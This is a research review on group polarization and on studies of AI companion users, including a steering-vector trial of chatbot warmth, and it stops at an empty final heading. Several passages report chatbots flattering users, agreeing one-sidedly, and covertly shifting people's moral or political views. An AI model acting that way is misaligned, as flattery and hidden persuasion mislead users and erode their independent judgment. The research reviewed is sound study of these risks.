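In 1961 James Stoner asked people to advise on dilemmas, such as whether a man should leave a secure job for a better-paid one that might not last. Groups chose riskier options than their members had chosen alone. Later researchers found other dilemmas on which groups became more cautious, and concluded that discussion moves groups further in the direction their members already lean. According to *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995), more than 200 studies have found this effect.

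Sherif's participants converged toward the middle instead of becoming more extreme, possibly because they only called out numbers. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* points out that they had no discussion. EBSCO's research guide suggests that people in the early conformity experiments had little reason to care about the task, and that polarization is likely when a topic involves them personally. By that account, a conversation about whether to stay in touch with one's sister is more likely to lead to polarization than one about a dot of light.

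Polarization can occur without joint drift. Suppose three friends start at 60, 70 and 80 on a 100-point scale and all finish at 78. Their average has risen from 70 to 78, which counts as polarization, but nobody has gone beyond 80. Joint drift would require them to pass 80, and a change in the average doesn't show whether they did. Macmillan describes groups that did go further, making decisions more extreme than any member's first rating. Sunstein (2000) writes in *Deliberative Trouble?* that a jury's award of damages may well exceed the highest figure any juror had in mind beforehand.

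### The Colorado experiment

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested polarization with 63 citizens of two Colorado cities. Small groups from mostly liberal Boulder and separate groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The researchers compared members' opinions before and after the discussions.

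The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the gap between the cities grew significantly. Members of each group also became significantly more alike in their views. Anonymous answers showed both changes, which suggests that people were not just going along with the group in public.

Regression to the mean cannot explain this, since it would move extreme first answers towards the middle, and these answers moved outwards. A news event that pushed everyone the same way would not explain why the two cities moved apart. The experiment does not show how long the change lasted, but Macmillan cites a study by Liu and Latané in which people still held their group's more extreme position two weeks after the discussion. Sunstein expects extreme movement to be more likely when like-minded people meet regularly without much exposure to competing views.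 This situation is the closest parallel to months of companion use, but a single round of discussion cannot test his prediction.

### Arguments and social comparison

One explanation of polarization is that people hear new arguments for what they already think. Suppose three friends each know three arguments for cutting off contact with a critical relative and one argument against. If their arguments for it are all different but their argument against it is the same, then once they have shared them all, each friend knows nine arguments for and one against. The group can polarize this way even if every argument is sound and nobody hides anything.

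Brauer and colleagues summarise the evidence for this account. People shift when they see new arguments without learning the other members' positions, and the number and direction of the arguments predict how far a group shifts. Macmillan adds that people become more extreme after overhearing a like-minded discussion or reading a list of other people's arguments.

The other explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves as a little better than average by their group's standards. When they find that others agree with them more than they had thought, they adopt a more extreme position to stay above average. The psychologist Roger Brown described virtue in this sense as differing from the average "in the right direction and to the right degree". Experiments support this explanation too, since people can become more extreme after seeing only how others answered, without any discussion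 or arguments.

Macmillan concludes that both explanations have held up over time, citing Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of earlier experiments. Researchers have disagreed about whether both are necessary. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur defended the view that arguments alone are enough to explain the shift. Their critics, Sanders and Baron, held that comparison motivates the shift and arguments make it easier.

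Vinokur and Burnstein, in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, examined a case in which the two accounts predict opposite results. They formed groups, each with two opposing camps of similar size. If people mainly try to outdo their own side, the camps should move apart, but if people mainly respond to arguments they haven't heard, the camps should move closer together. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the camps moved much closer together. Ordinary polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. The camps moved less on popular topics, where members had presumably already heard most of the arguments. The results favour the argument account for divided groups, though they don't rule out a role for comparison among people who agree.

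### Stating a view and hearing it reused

Both explanations concern what people hear from others. Brauer and colleagues suspected that speaking matters too, because people in a discussion usually state their own view several times. In ordinary conversation, someone who talks about an issue a lot also hears about it a lot, so they designed two studies to separate speaking from hearing.

In the first, they formed 35 groups of four students who leaned the same way on five political issues. Members met 15 times in rotating pairs, and each spoke for 30 seconds while the other listened in silence. A fixed schedule determined how many times each student stated a view on an issue (zero to six) and heard one (zero to five). The two counts were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.06). Afterwards the students rated the issues on a 29-point scale, and the researchers measured extremity as distance from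 the midpoint, up to 14.

Students' views on the issues they discussed ended up about one point more extreme than their views on undiscussed issues, after adjustment for their first ratings. Each time students stated their own view added 0.09 points, so six statements added about half a point. Hearing others' views more often had no reliable effect. Hearing from one more person added 0.21 points, but this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

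The researchers then studied transcripts from 16 of the groups. Stating a view had a larger effect in groups whose members reused each other's arguments (a correlation of 0.62). The correlation was only 0.35 when students repeated their own arguments. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the arguments, the first correlation was still 0.54, so quality did not explain the result.

The second study tested reuse experimentally, with 44 groups of three who talked more freely for 16 minutes. One member of each group was secretly told either to reuse the others' arguments or to avoid them. In groups where that member was told to reuse arguments, each extra statement of a view added 0.44 points of extremity. In the other groups it added 0.14, which was not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two conditions reached the usual threshold for statistical significance only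 after the researchers left out one group whose members had almost nothing to say about any issue. Members told to avoid reusing arguments often did so anyway, so the study may have understated the effect.

Brauer and colleagues think the most likely reason is validation, where people who hear someone else use their argument conclude that it must have been a good one. The researchers also consider whether hearing the argument from someone else makes it easier to remember, or makes the person who first used it feel more committed to it.

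### Discussions that do not polarize

Some of the best evidence that discussion does not routinely polarize people comes from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public discusses policy. The organisers assign people to small groups at random and send them balanced briefing materials in advance. Moderators guide the discussions lightly, and panels of experts answer questions. Participants give their opinions in anonymous questionnaires before and after. The organisers do not ask for a group decision, and they discourage votes and shows of hands.

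Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, analysed 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of group and issue. On a scale from 0 to 1, they defined polarization as

*P* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) × *S*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the group's average before and after, and *S* is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A positive *P* means that the group moved towards the extreme it was already nearer to.

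Only 45.4% of the combinations had a positive *P*, and the average was −0.022, a very slight move in the other direction. Opinions within a group became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but only slightly. Participants did change their minds, moving an average of 0.203 on the scale, a fifth of its length, but they did not move consistently towards the extremes.

Co-author James Fishkin has long run Deliberative Polls, but Sunstein, who worries far more about polarization, accepts that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize. Sunstein attributes this to the setting, in which participants receive materials with competing claims on each issue. Luskin and colleagues also emphasise the random mix of members and the absence of a group decision, but acknowledge there is little systematic evidence on what each feature contributes.

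Of these conditions, mixed membership has the most direct experimental support. The two sides in Vinokur and Burnstein's divided groups moved closer together without a Deliberative Poll's other safeguards, and Macmillan cites a study in which adding one member of the opposing party made a political group's votes less extreme. The evidence for balanced materials and moderators comes more from comparing whole events, which differ in many ways at once.

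A more extreme view is not always worse. Luskin and colleagues point out that people may sit near the middle of a scale because they have never thought about the issue, and that careful thought could move them towards one end. Sunstein defends some discussion among like-minded people because mixed groups tend to give the least weight to members with low social status. Someone from a hostile family might need to talk to others with similar families before they could put their complaint into words.

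### A pair made of a person and a companion

New arguments can clearly affect a companion's user, since written arguments are enough to change people's views. Friends can offer only the arguments they know, whereas a language model can usually argue either side. The effect depends on which side it argues unprompted. If Otto, the invented companion from the opening example, mostly supplies reasons for what Tess has just typed, she could end up with a more one-sided set of arguments than any group of friends would give her. Randomised trials of sycophantic advice can show how one-sided replies affect people.

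Social comparison is harder to apply to AI companions. However often Otto agrees with Tess, she is hearing from only one source, and in Brauer and colleagues' first study, the number of people a student heard from seemed to matter more than the number of times the student heard a view. Otto's replies may influence Tess more if she takes them as a sample of what sensible people think. A companion has no reputation in a group to protect, but a sycophantic reply that goes slightly further than the user did would have much the same effect as a group member trying to outdo the others.

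Repeated expression is the explanation for polarization that best fits companion use. Tess types out her grievances night after night, and chatbots often restate a user's points before answering. With stored memory, Otto may repeat an argument she first made in March. But Brauer and colleagues studied at most six scheduled statements in one session, so it would be a mistake to multiply their half-point result by the number of nights in a year. Their participants also heard fellow students repeat their arguments, and a chatbot's paraphrase may not feel like the same kind of endorsement.

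Neither set of pair experiments settles the matter. Sherif's pairs stayed together for several sessions but never discussed anything, while the students in Brauer and colleagues' first study kept changing partners and could not respond to each other. A closer test would follow fixed pairs through repeated conversations about something they care about.

Polarization also cannot explain all of Tess's invented path. She starts at 30 and Otto at 20, so both lean against cutting off a critical relative, and polarization alone would make them lean further against it. Instead, they finish near 75 and 79. On Luskin and colleagues' measure, that gives a *P* of about −0.52, which would be a large move away from the nearer extreme. In the worked example, the small excess in Otto's replies takes Tess past the midpoint after about 20 sessions, and polarization would push her in the same direction only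 after that. But the two might agree from the first evening that her sister is unkind, and polarization on that question could add to the push.

A study of companions should therefore record which side of the scale each party is on and how extreme they are. Private ratings before and after the conversations, like those in Colorado and the Deliberative Polls, would capture both. The other safeguards are mostly missing from a companion chat, which has no moderator and no member with a different view. Users can ask for the opposing case, but those who already feel sure have little reason to. A provider could have the companion offer it unasked.

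## Companion-app users followed over weeks, months and years

Researchers have followed chatbot users, including people with AI companions, for periods of a few weeks to about a year. They mostly recorded loneliness, closeness and wellbeing, and none of the main studies reports a measure of values. The studies do show how much people confide in a companion over time, what they come to expect from it, and how much they socialize with other people.

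### Interviews with Replika users

Much of the early evidence comes from interviews. Skjuve and co-authors (2021, 2022) reported that Replika eased some users' loneliness, and that people who came to a chatbot for practical reasons could start using it more personally.

Lopez Torres (2023), in *Before and After Lockdown*, interviewed 20 adult Replika users twice, in rounds that began in March 2022 and May 2023. At the first interview, the average relationship was nine months old and the oldest had lasted four years. At the second, 16 people still had their companion, but all of them used it less, and half also felt that it mattered less. The four who had stopped mostly blamed technical limits and changes to the app. A study that follows only active users would miss relationships that fade like this.

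Some users had changed how they talked to Replika. Certain words sometimes triggered canned replies, so a few people used a thesaurus to find synonyms. One user, whose mother had had Alzheimer's disease, drew on that experience to accept the companion's forgetfulness. These users developed small norms about what to say and what to expect by adapting to the software.

The same forgetfulness made some people more open. One participant felt free to share private matters because the companion would "just turn around and forget it five minutes later". Companions that store memories no longer offer that protection, but users might keep the habit of telling them everything. Another participant said that talking to a companion without fear of judgment had helped them embrace their identity as a trans person. This is the closest thing to a change in values in the interviews, and the participant welcomed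 it. But the evidence is the participant's own recollection, since nobody had recorded participants' views before they began using Replika.

People also get used to having a companion available at any hour, which few friends can be. In Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* (2025), researchers asked people when in the day they turned to chatbots and repeatedly heard "When I'm alone." That could be late at night, during insomnia, or in a gap between a meeting and a date.

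Lopez Torres recruited participants from Reddit communities about AI companions and required at least three months of regular use. The interviews therefore exclude minors, people who quit early, and users who never discuss their companion online.

### Meeting an unfamiliar chatbot

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, first surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters and other personas. The survey's 22 measures included how humanlike the companion seemed, how much people disclosed to it, and how attached to it they felt. The researchers then had 110 of these people chat once a week for four weeks with "Study Bot", a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. From the second week, it could draw on the person's earlier sessions. Participants rated Study Bot on the same measures after each chat.

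| Week | Participants | Measures on which Study Bot differed significantly from the person's own companion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 8 of 22 |
| 2 | 95 | 18 of 22 |
| 3 | 91 | 16 of 22 |
| 4 | 84 | 9 of 22 |

Hwang and colleagues fitted a curve to the gap between Study Bot and people's own companions on each measure, and concluded that 16 of the 22 measures converged during the study. But the gap was about the same in the first week as in the last. More likely, people brought expectations from their own companion, were disappointed in the second week, and then warmed to Study Bot. Hwang and colleagues also report a strong "carry-over effect", in which people's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of Study Bot.

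Dropout could account for some of the recovery. Twenty-six people left after the first week, and if they were the most disappointed, the average would have risen without anyone changing their mind. The smaller group also makes any remaining difference harder to detect. And because participants rated their own companion only once, before the chats began, the study can't show whether their views of it shifted too.

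Carry-over makes it harder to choose a baseline. If Tess left Otto for a new app in September, she would bring the expectations she had by then with her. A researcher who first questioned her when she joined the new app would record the position she had reached with Otto as her starting point.

Openness took longer to develop than some other perceptions. On a seven-point scale, participants rated what they told Study Bot as less deep than what they told their own companion, by 0.96 points in the first week and 0.54 points in the fourth. They were still probably more open than most users, because Hwang and colleagues invited only people who had already handed over chat records from several sessions.

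### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) is the largest study to follow people for a year. It surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially, for example for conversation or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt.

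To find out which came first, researchers can use a cross-lagged design, which predicts each outcome from the previous values of both. In its simplest form, with 1 for one survey and 2 for the next:

isolation₂ = *a* × isolation₁ + *b* × use₁

use₂ = *c* × use₁ + *d* × isolation₁

The coefficients *a* and *c* measure how much people stay the same between surveys, and *b* and *d* are the cross-lagged coefficients. If *b* is positive, then among people who were equally isolated at the first survey, those who used chatbots more were more isolated at the second. Dohnány and colleagues used the same logic to test two-way influence in their simulated conversations about the missed lunch.

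Folk and Dunn found that greater isolation predicted more social chatbot use four months later, and that more use predicted greater isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant fall in connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes this difference to feelings of isolation changing more easily than a person's stable view of their social life.

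Measurement error is another possible explanation, because isolation was measured with a single question. Suppose chatbot use has no effect, people's true isolation never changes, and chatbot use and true isolation have a correlation of 0.3. If only half the variation in answers reflects real differences between people, adjusting for the first answer removes only part of those differences, and *b* in the simple equation is 0.11. On a scale where 90% of the variation is real, *b* drops to 0.03. These numbers are invented, but they show how a noisy question could produce a link that disappears on a better scale. A stricter version of the design, which compares each person with their own average, is less exposed to this problem.

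A cross-lagged design also can't rule out a third factor that affects the two outcomes at different speeds. If a quarrel with her sister sent Tess to Otto within days but left her isolated only months later, her chatbot use would seem to come before her isolation. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves and other major events, but a slow family estrangement would not show up on such a list. An effect that builds and fades within a few weeks could also go undetected between surveys. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

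Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Another 466 completed three, and the other 704 completed one or two. Only 26% to 30% used chatbots socially at any given survey, so most participants were not using a chatbot as a companion. Dunn says it remains unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

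*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 existing Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described their relationship with the chatbot at least partly as companionship rose from 173 to 217.

People who used the app more intensively at first were more likely to use it for companionship a year later, and they disclosed more. Early disclosure did not predict heavier use later, which suggests that people opened up because they talked to the chatbot often, rather than the other way round. People who used the app more at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that companions displace human contact. However, they measured in-person time only at the second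 survey, so people may equally have turned to the chatbot because they already had little company.

Roughly 700 of the 743 people who did not return had left Prolific, the website Zhang and colleagues used to recruit them. Intensive users and people with higher initial wellbeing were less likely to come back. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it cannot fully make up for the missing data from the heaviest users, who matter most for a study of drift. Zhang and colleagues also could not see how Character.AI had changed its models or rules over the year.

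### Two weeks without AI

Surveys record how people choose to use chatbots, so they can't show what would happen if the same people stopped. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages from other devices. Giving the second group a one-day break made the two groups' experiences more alike, so people had less reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

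Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, whose members also saw more people in person. Some described asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. By then, ChatGPT use did not differ significantly between the groups among people who shared their logs.

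The reduction in loneliness was greater for people who had held their accounts longer, but daily time spent on AI made no difference. It may therefore be worth recording length of use separately from daily use in a study of value drift. However, participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The bonus was also $80 for the longer break and $5.71 for the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they weighted the data to account for the unequal dropout.

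The design resembles the randomised pause that would test whether a companion was sustaining a user's new norm. But Zhao and colleagues did not ask participants to judge what was acceptable before and after the break, and few participants seem to have had a companion. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. To qualify, people also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would screen out many of those most attached to a companion. The findings are therefore weak evidence of what a pause would do to Tess. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which did test companions, found no significant effect on social health.

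### When the company changes the companion

A sudden app update is a natural experiment because it changes the companion but not the user. Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023 is the best-known case. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a user named Butterworth, whose companion of three years, Lily Rose, suddenly began to rebuff him. They had started as friends and later marked themselves as "married" in the app.

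De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after, and positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The negative share rose much more than it had over the same weeks of 2022. But the number of posts per day roughly quadrupled, so some of the change may come from upset users who had rarely posted before.

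De Freitas later studied the same event alongside OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, using 54,861 posts. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT, and that users of both described their chatbot as "gone" or "someone else". Daily counts in the earlier study also imply that about 38% of Replika posts were negative after the update, but that about 25% were negative before it, nearly twice the 13% in the later study. The size of the effect therefore depends on how researchers measure the baseline, even when they know the exact date of the change.

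*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 such events on 19 platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards, and several increases were larger when the change removed features that had supported the relationship. Except where users lost access altogether, the study included only events with a documented negative reaction, so its average describes updates that upset people rather than updates in general.

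These reactions show that users had come to rely on certain norms, such as that a companion returns affection, but not that the norms had drifted. Erotic roleplay was a paid feature, and some people may have subscribed because they wanted it from the start. For them, the update broke a norm they had brought to the app. Butterworth's relationship is a better candidate for drift because it began as a friendship, but nobody recorded at the beginning what he thought of "marrying" a chatbot.

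In March 2023, Replika's maker let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version. When Lopez Torres began the second round of interviews two months later, many users who had lost erotic roleplay still felt their companions were not the same. The restored version may have behaved differently from the original, or the users may have changed during the weeks without it. The interviews cannot separate these explanations, but running the same probes on both versions would help.

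Users may also try to bring back the companion they remember. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) examines how people create, maintain and recover companions on ChatGPT, using Reddit discussions, 43 survey responses and interviews. If people rebuild a companion after an update, their own influence on it soon mixes with the update's effects. The cleanest measurements would come from the first few days after the update, provided researchers had questioned users beforehand. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 before its release, so a team could have asked ChatGPT users the week before what they considered acceptable, then tracked whether their answers moved towards those of the new model.

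## A four-week trial with chatbots of graded warmth

People choose their own companions, so a survey of users can't show how much of a change comes from the chatbot's behaviour and how much from the kind of person who picks it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned British adults to chatbots that differed in warmth, and paid them to talk to the same one every weekday for four weeks. They posted the paper in December 2025 and later revised it, with small changes to some figures.

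### Turning warmth into a dose

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations while the model runs. If they have chosen it well, it changes one trait of the replies and leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact. With *h* for the activations, *v* for the vector and λ (lambda) for a multiplier that sets the strength:

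*h*(steered) = *h* + λ*v*

Kirk and colleagues applied this to Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the model behaves as Meta released it. Positive values make it warm ("relationship-seeking" in the paper), so it jokes, expresses simulated emotion, claims to have experiences of its own and acts as though it is invested in the user. Negative values make it reserved and formal.

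To find *v*, the researchers had three language models write thousands of test cases, each with a warm reply *w* and a reserved reply *r* to the same message. They then trained the vector using a quantity that can be written as

*G*(*d*) = log [*P*(*w* | *h* + *dv*) / *P*(*w* | *h*)] − log [*P*(*r* | *h* + *dv*) / *P*(*r* | *h*)]

where *P* is the probability that the model gives a reply, and *d* is 1 when they add the vector and −1 when they subtract it. If adding the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the reserved one, *G* is log 4, or about 1.4. Training adjusts *v* to make *G* positive when *d* is 1 and negative when *d* is −1, so that one vector works in both directions.

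In a separate study, 297 people rated the chatbots as steadily warmer as λ rose from −1 to 1, with little loss of coherence.

Users can override a written instruction to be warm, though it would have been simpler to use than steering. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the chatbot partway through a conversation to act more like a tool. Models following written instructions dropped 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, which eliminated the intended difference. The steered model moved less than 0.25 points, though the researchers tested this at λ = ±1.5, stronger than any setting in the trial.

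Besides making the model warmer, the vector raised its average score on a sycophancy test from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The warm chatbots in the trial therefore probably flattered people more, and the results can't separate the effects of the two traits. Trials that vary flattery directly are better suited to separating them.

### The design

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 adults through Prolific to match the UK census on age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of chatbot warmth, one of two subjects for the chats, and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. This made 20 combinations of about 100 people each.

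People in the emotional group chose from 25 topics covering health, careers and relationships. Those in the political group chose from 25 British policy issues, and the chatbot always argued for the proposal. In the memory condition, the chatbot received summaries of each person's earlier chats, written by another model. Each chat lasted five to ten minutes, so 20 sessions totalled 100 to 200 minutes over the month, which someone who talks to a companion every evening could exceed in a week.

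Another 1,506 people had only one session with the chatbot. About a month later, 1,303 of them answered a second survey.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a person may keep reaching for a phone they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every chat to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was "separation distress": every Friday, they asked people how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over.

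After the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3.2 points in total, while ratings of the reserved ones rose by 0.19 points a session, or about 3.6 in total. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people finding the reserved chatbots more engaging over time. People found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

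Separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm chatbots, averaged over the month. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster at the warmer settings. Most of the rise came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, people knew the chats would resume on Monday, but on the last Friday they were losing the chatbot for good. The jump may reflect this change in circumstances more than attachment growing over the month. The permanent ending doesn't explain why distress was higher with the warm chatbots, since everyone faced it.

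People also felt better understood by the warm chatbots, by 10 points. But this feeling declined by 1.7 points a week across all groups, and faster at the warmer settings. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with a healthy friendship, in which the novelty also wears off but the sense of being understood deepens.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation to say goodbye. The pay was fixed, so accepting took time and earned them nothing extra. About 44% accepted, compared with 28% of those who had met the chatbot only once. Moderately warm chatbots received the most goodbyes, but the most reserved one also received many, possibly because people were curious how it would respond. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the most reserved chatbot felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

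Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and their wanting had each gone up or down. Both rose for about 45% of people and fell for about 19%. About 13% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming. That percentage is hard to interpret because weekly ratings are noisy and some people will fall into each category by chance. Wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 42%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 29% of people would show the dependency pattern, more than the 23% observed.

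Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. In the revised analysis, one additional person showed the dependency pattern for every 23 who had a warm chatbot instead of a reserved one, and for every 23 who had emotional chats instead of political ones. Among people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional chats, there was one additional case for every 11 people, or about 9 percentage points more than among people who had neither. The corresponding numbers in the first version of the paper were 20, 28 and 12.

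The published summary of Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, which covers research by the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the phrase "addiction-like patterns". This seems too strong for a difference in the direction of people's ratings. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review which concluded that the 12 studies it examined do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction to robots and chatbots. Kirk and colleagues say that clinical markers of dependence need further research.

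### Moderate warmth had the strongest pull

The chatbot with λ = 0.5 scored highest on engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship. The warmest one, at λ = 1, did worse. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people become wary when a machine shows too much emotion or claims to have lived through things. Because the trial tested only five settings, the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

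Researchers who compared only the default model with the warmest one could have missed this peak and concluded that warmth makes little difference. Pharmacologists test several doses of a drug for the same reason.

The researchers had an LLM judge rate replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to see where ordinary chatbots fall on this scale. Relationship-seeking scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28. That is fairly close to the setting with the strongest pull, though the judge rated single replies, not weeks-long relationships.

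### Wellbeing after a month

Warm chatbots put people in a slightly better mood than reserved ones, by about 3 points, but the benefit shrank over the month. Before and after the trial, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (−0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) or social health (0.05 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.13). These intervals exclude large effects but not small ones, such as the 0.10 reduction in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks.

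People who talked about their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.09 standard deviations) than those who talked about politics. Compared with people who had only one session, the political group had improved by 0.16 and the emotional group had barely changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit more than direct harm.

### The measures closest to values and norms

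Four of the trial's questions are about what people think a chatbot is and what place it should have in their lives. The table shows how much higher people who used warm chatbots scored than people who used reserved ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Question | Difference in points | When the researchers asked |
|---|---|---|
| Is this AI more like a friend than a tool? | 14.5 | Every week |
| Do AI assistants seem conscious? | 11.0 | At the end |
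| Are AI assistants actually conscious, with feelings and self-awareness? | 4.9 | At the end |
| How likely are you to seek AI companionship in future? | 5.8 | Before and at the end |

The difference on the friend-or-tool question is one of the largest in the trial, though on average people still saw the chatbot as a tool. The difference had appeared by the first Friday and then stayed about the same. Emotional chats moved people another 5.7 points towards "friend", and memory moved them 3 points.

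Most people also remained sceptical that AI is conscious. The question was about AI assistants in general, so people seem to have applied their impression of one chatbot to others. Among those who had only one session, the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to these beliefs a month later.

Emotional chats raised the desire for future AI companionship by 7.4 points, slightly more than warmth did. People who felt sadder about losing the trial's chatbot also wanted more AI companionship in future. This fits a feedback loop in which using a companion increases the desire for one, but people already drawn to companions would probably score high on both.

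None of these questions measures a value directly. Seeing Otto as a friend is a view of a relationship, and thinking he is conscious is a belief about facts. Such a belief can still affect someone's values. If Tess comes to think that Otto has feelings, she may decide that she owes him loyalty and that her sister is cruel to mock him. But the researchers didn't ask about such obligations. When they asked whether an AI feels hurt by insults, they told people to set aside whether insulting it is wrong.

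The researchers came closer to measuring norms before the trial began, when they asked participants whether it is acceptable for an AI to express emotions and whether relationships between people and AI are permissible. The paper uses the answers to separate enthusiasts (56% of participants) from sceptics (44%), and describes these answers only as a measure taken before the chats. Repeating the questions on the last day would have shown whether a month with a warm chatbot changed what people find acceptable.

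Enthusiasts later scored higher than sceptics on every marker of what Kirk and colleagues call susceptibility, often by more than 15 points. People who already used AI heavily rated their wish for future companionship 20 points higher than people who rarely or never used AI. Yet the researchers ran 104 tests of whether some kinds of people responded more strongly to a warm chatbot combined with emotional chats, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Enthusiasts seem to have given higher ratings whichever chatbot they had, which doesn't show that the chatbot changed them more.

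Every week, participants also talked with the chatbot about a moral dilemma and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues reserved those results for a separate paper, which may provide more direct evidence on values. The results could extend the experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which a chatbot shifted people's moral judgments but had been instructed to do so without revealing the direction. The weekly dilemmas could show whether warmth makes a chatbot more persuasive and whether its influence builds up over four weeks.

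### What the design can establish

The trial assigned warm chatbots at random, so the unmeasured differences between people that complicate Folk and Dunn's survey can't easily explain a 14-point gap. Dropout rates were also similar across the groups.

Repeated sessions let researchers compare trends as well as averages. The overall rise in separation distress could have many causes, including the approaching end of the study. But the season, payments and end date were the same for everyone, so if distress rises faster at the warmer settings, the setting is the most likely reason. A single session would also have been misleading about engagement, because the 11-point advantage on the first day was nearly three times the eventual one. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth is most appealing.

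The comparison between a month of chats and a single chat is weaker, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately. People willing to sign up for 20 sessions may already be more inclined to say goodbye to a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) randomised the amount of exposure, assigning 3,160 people to a control group, a single-shot group, or eight weeks with an assistant that could argue one side of the debate on universal basic income. But people in the eight-week group had an average of only 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its side, and 56% had none. The small effect on their views may therefore reflect how little persuasion they received.

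Most of the trial's results compare warm chatbots with deliberately impersonal ones, so they measure the effect of warmth rather than of having a companion. Because the researchers asked about consciousness only at the end, the 11-point difference could mean that warm chatbots raised people's impressions of chatbot consciousness, that reserved ones lowered them, or both. The default model at λ = 0 offers a more natural comparison.

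### A companion whose warmth could not change

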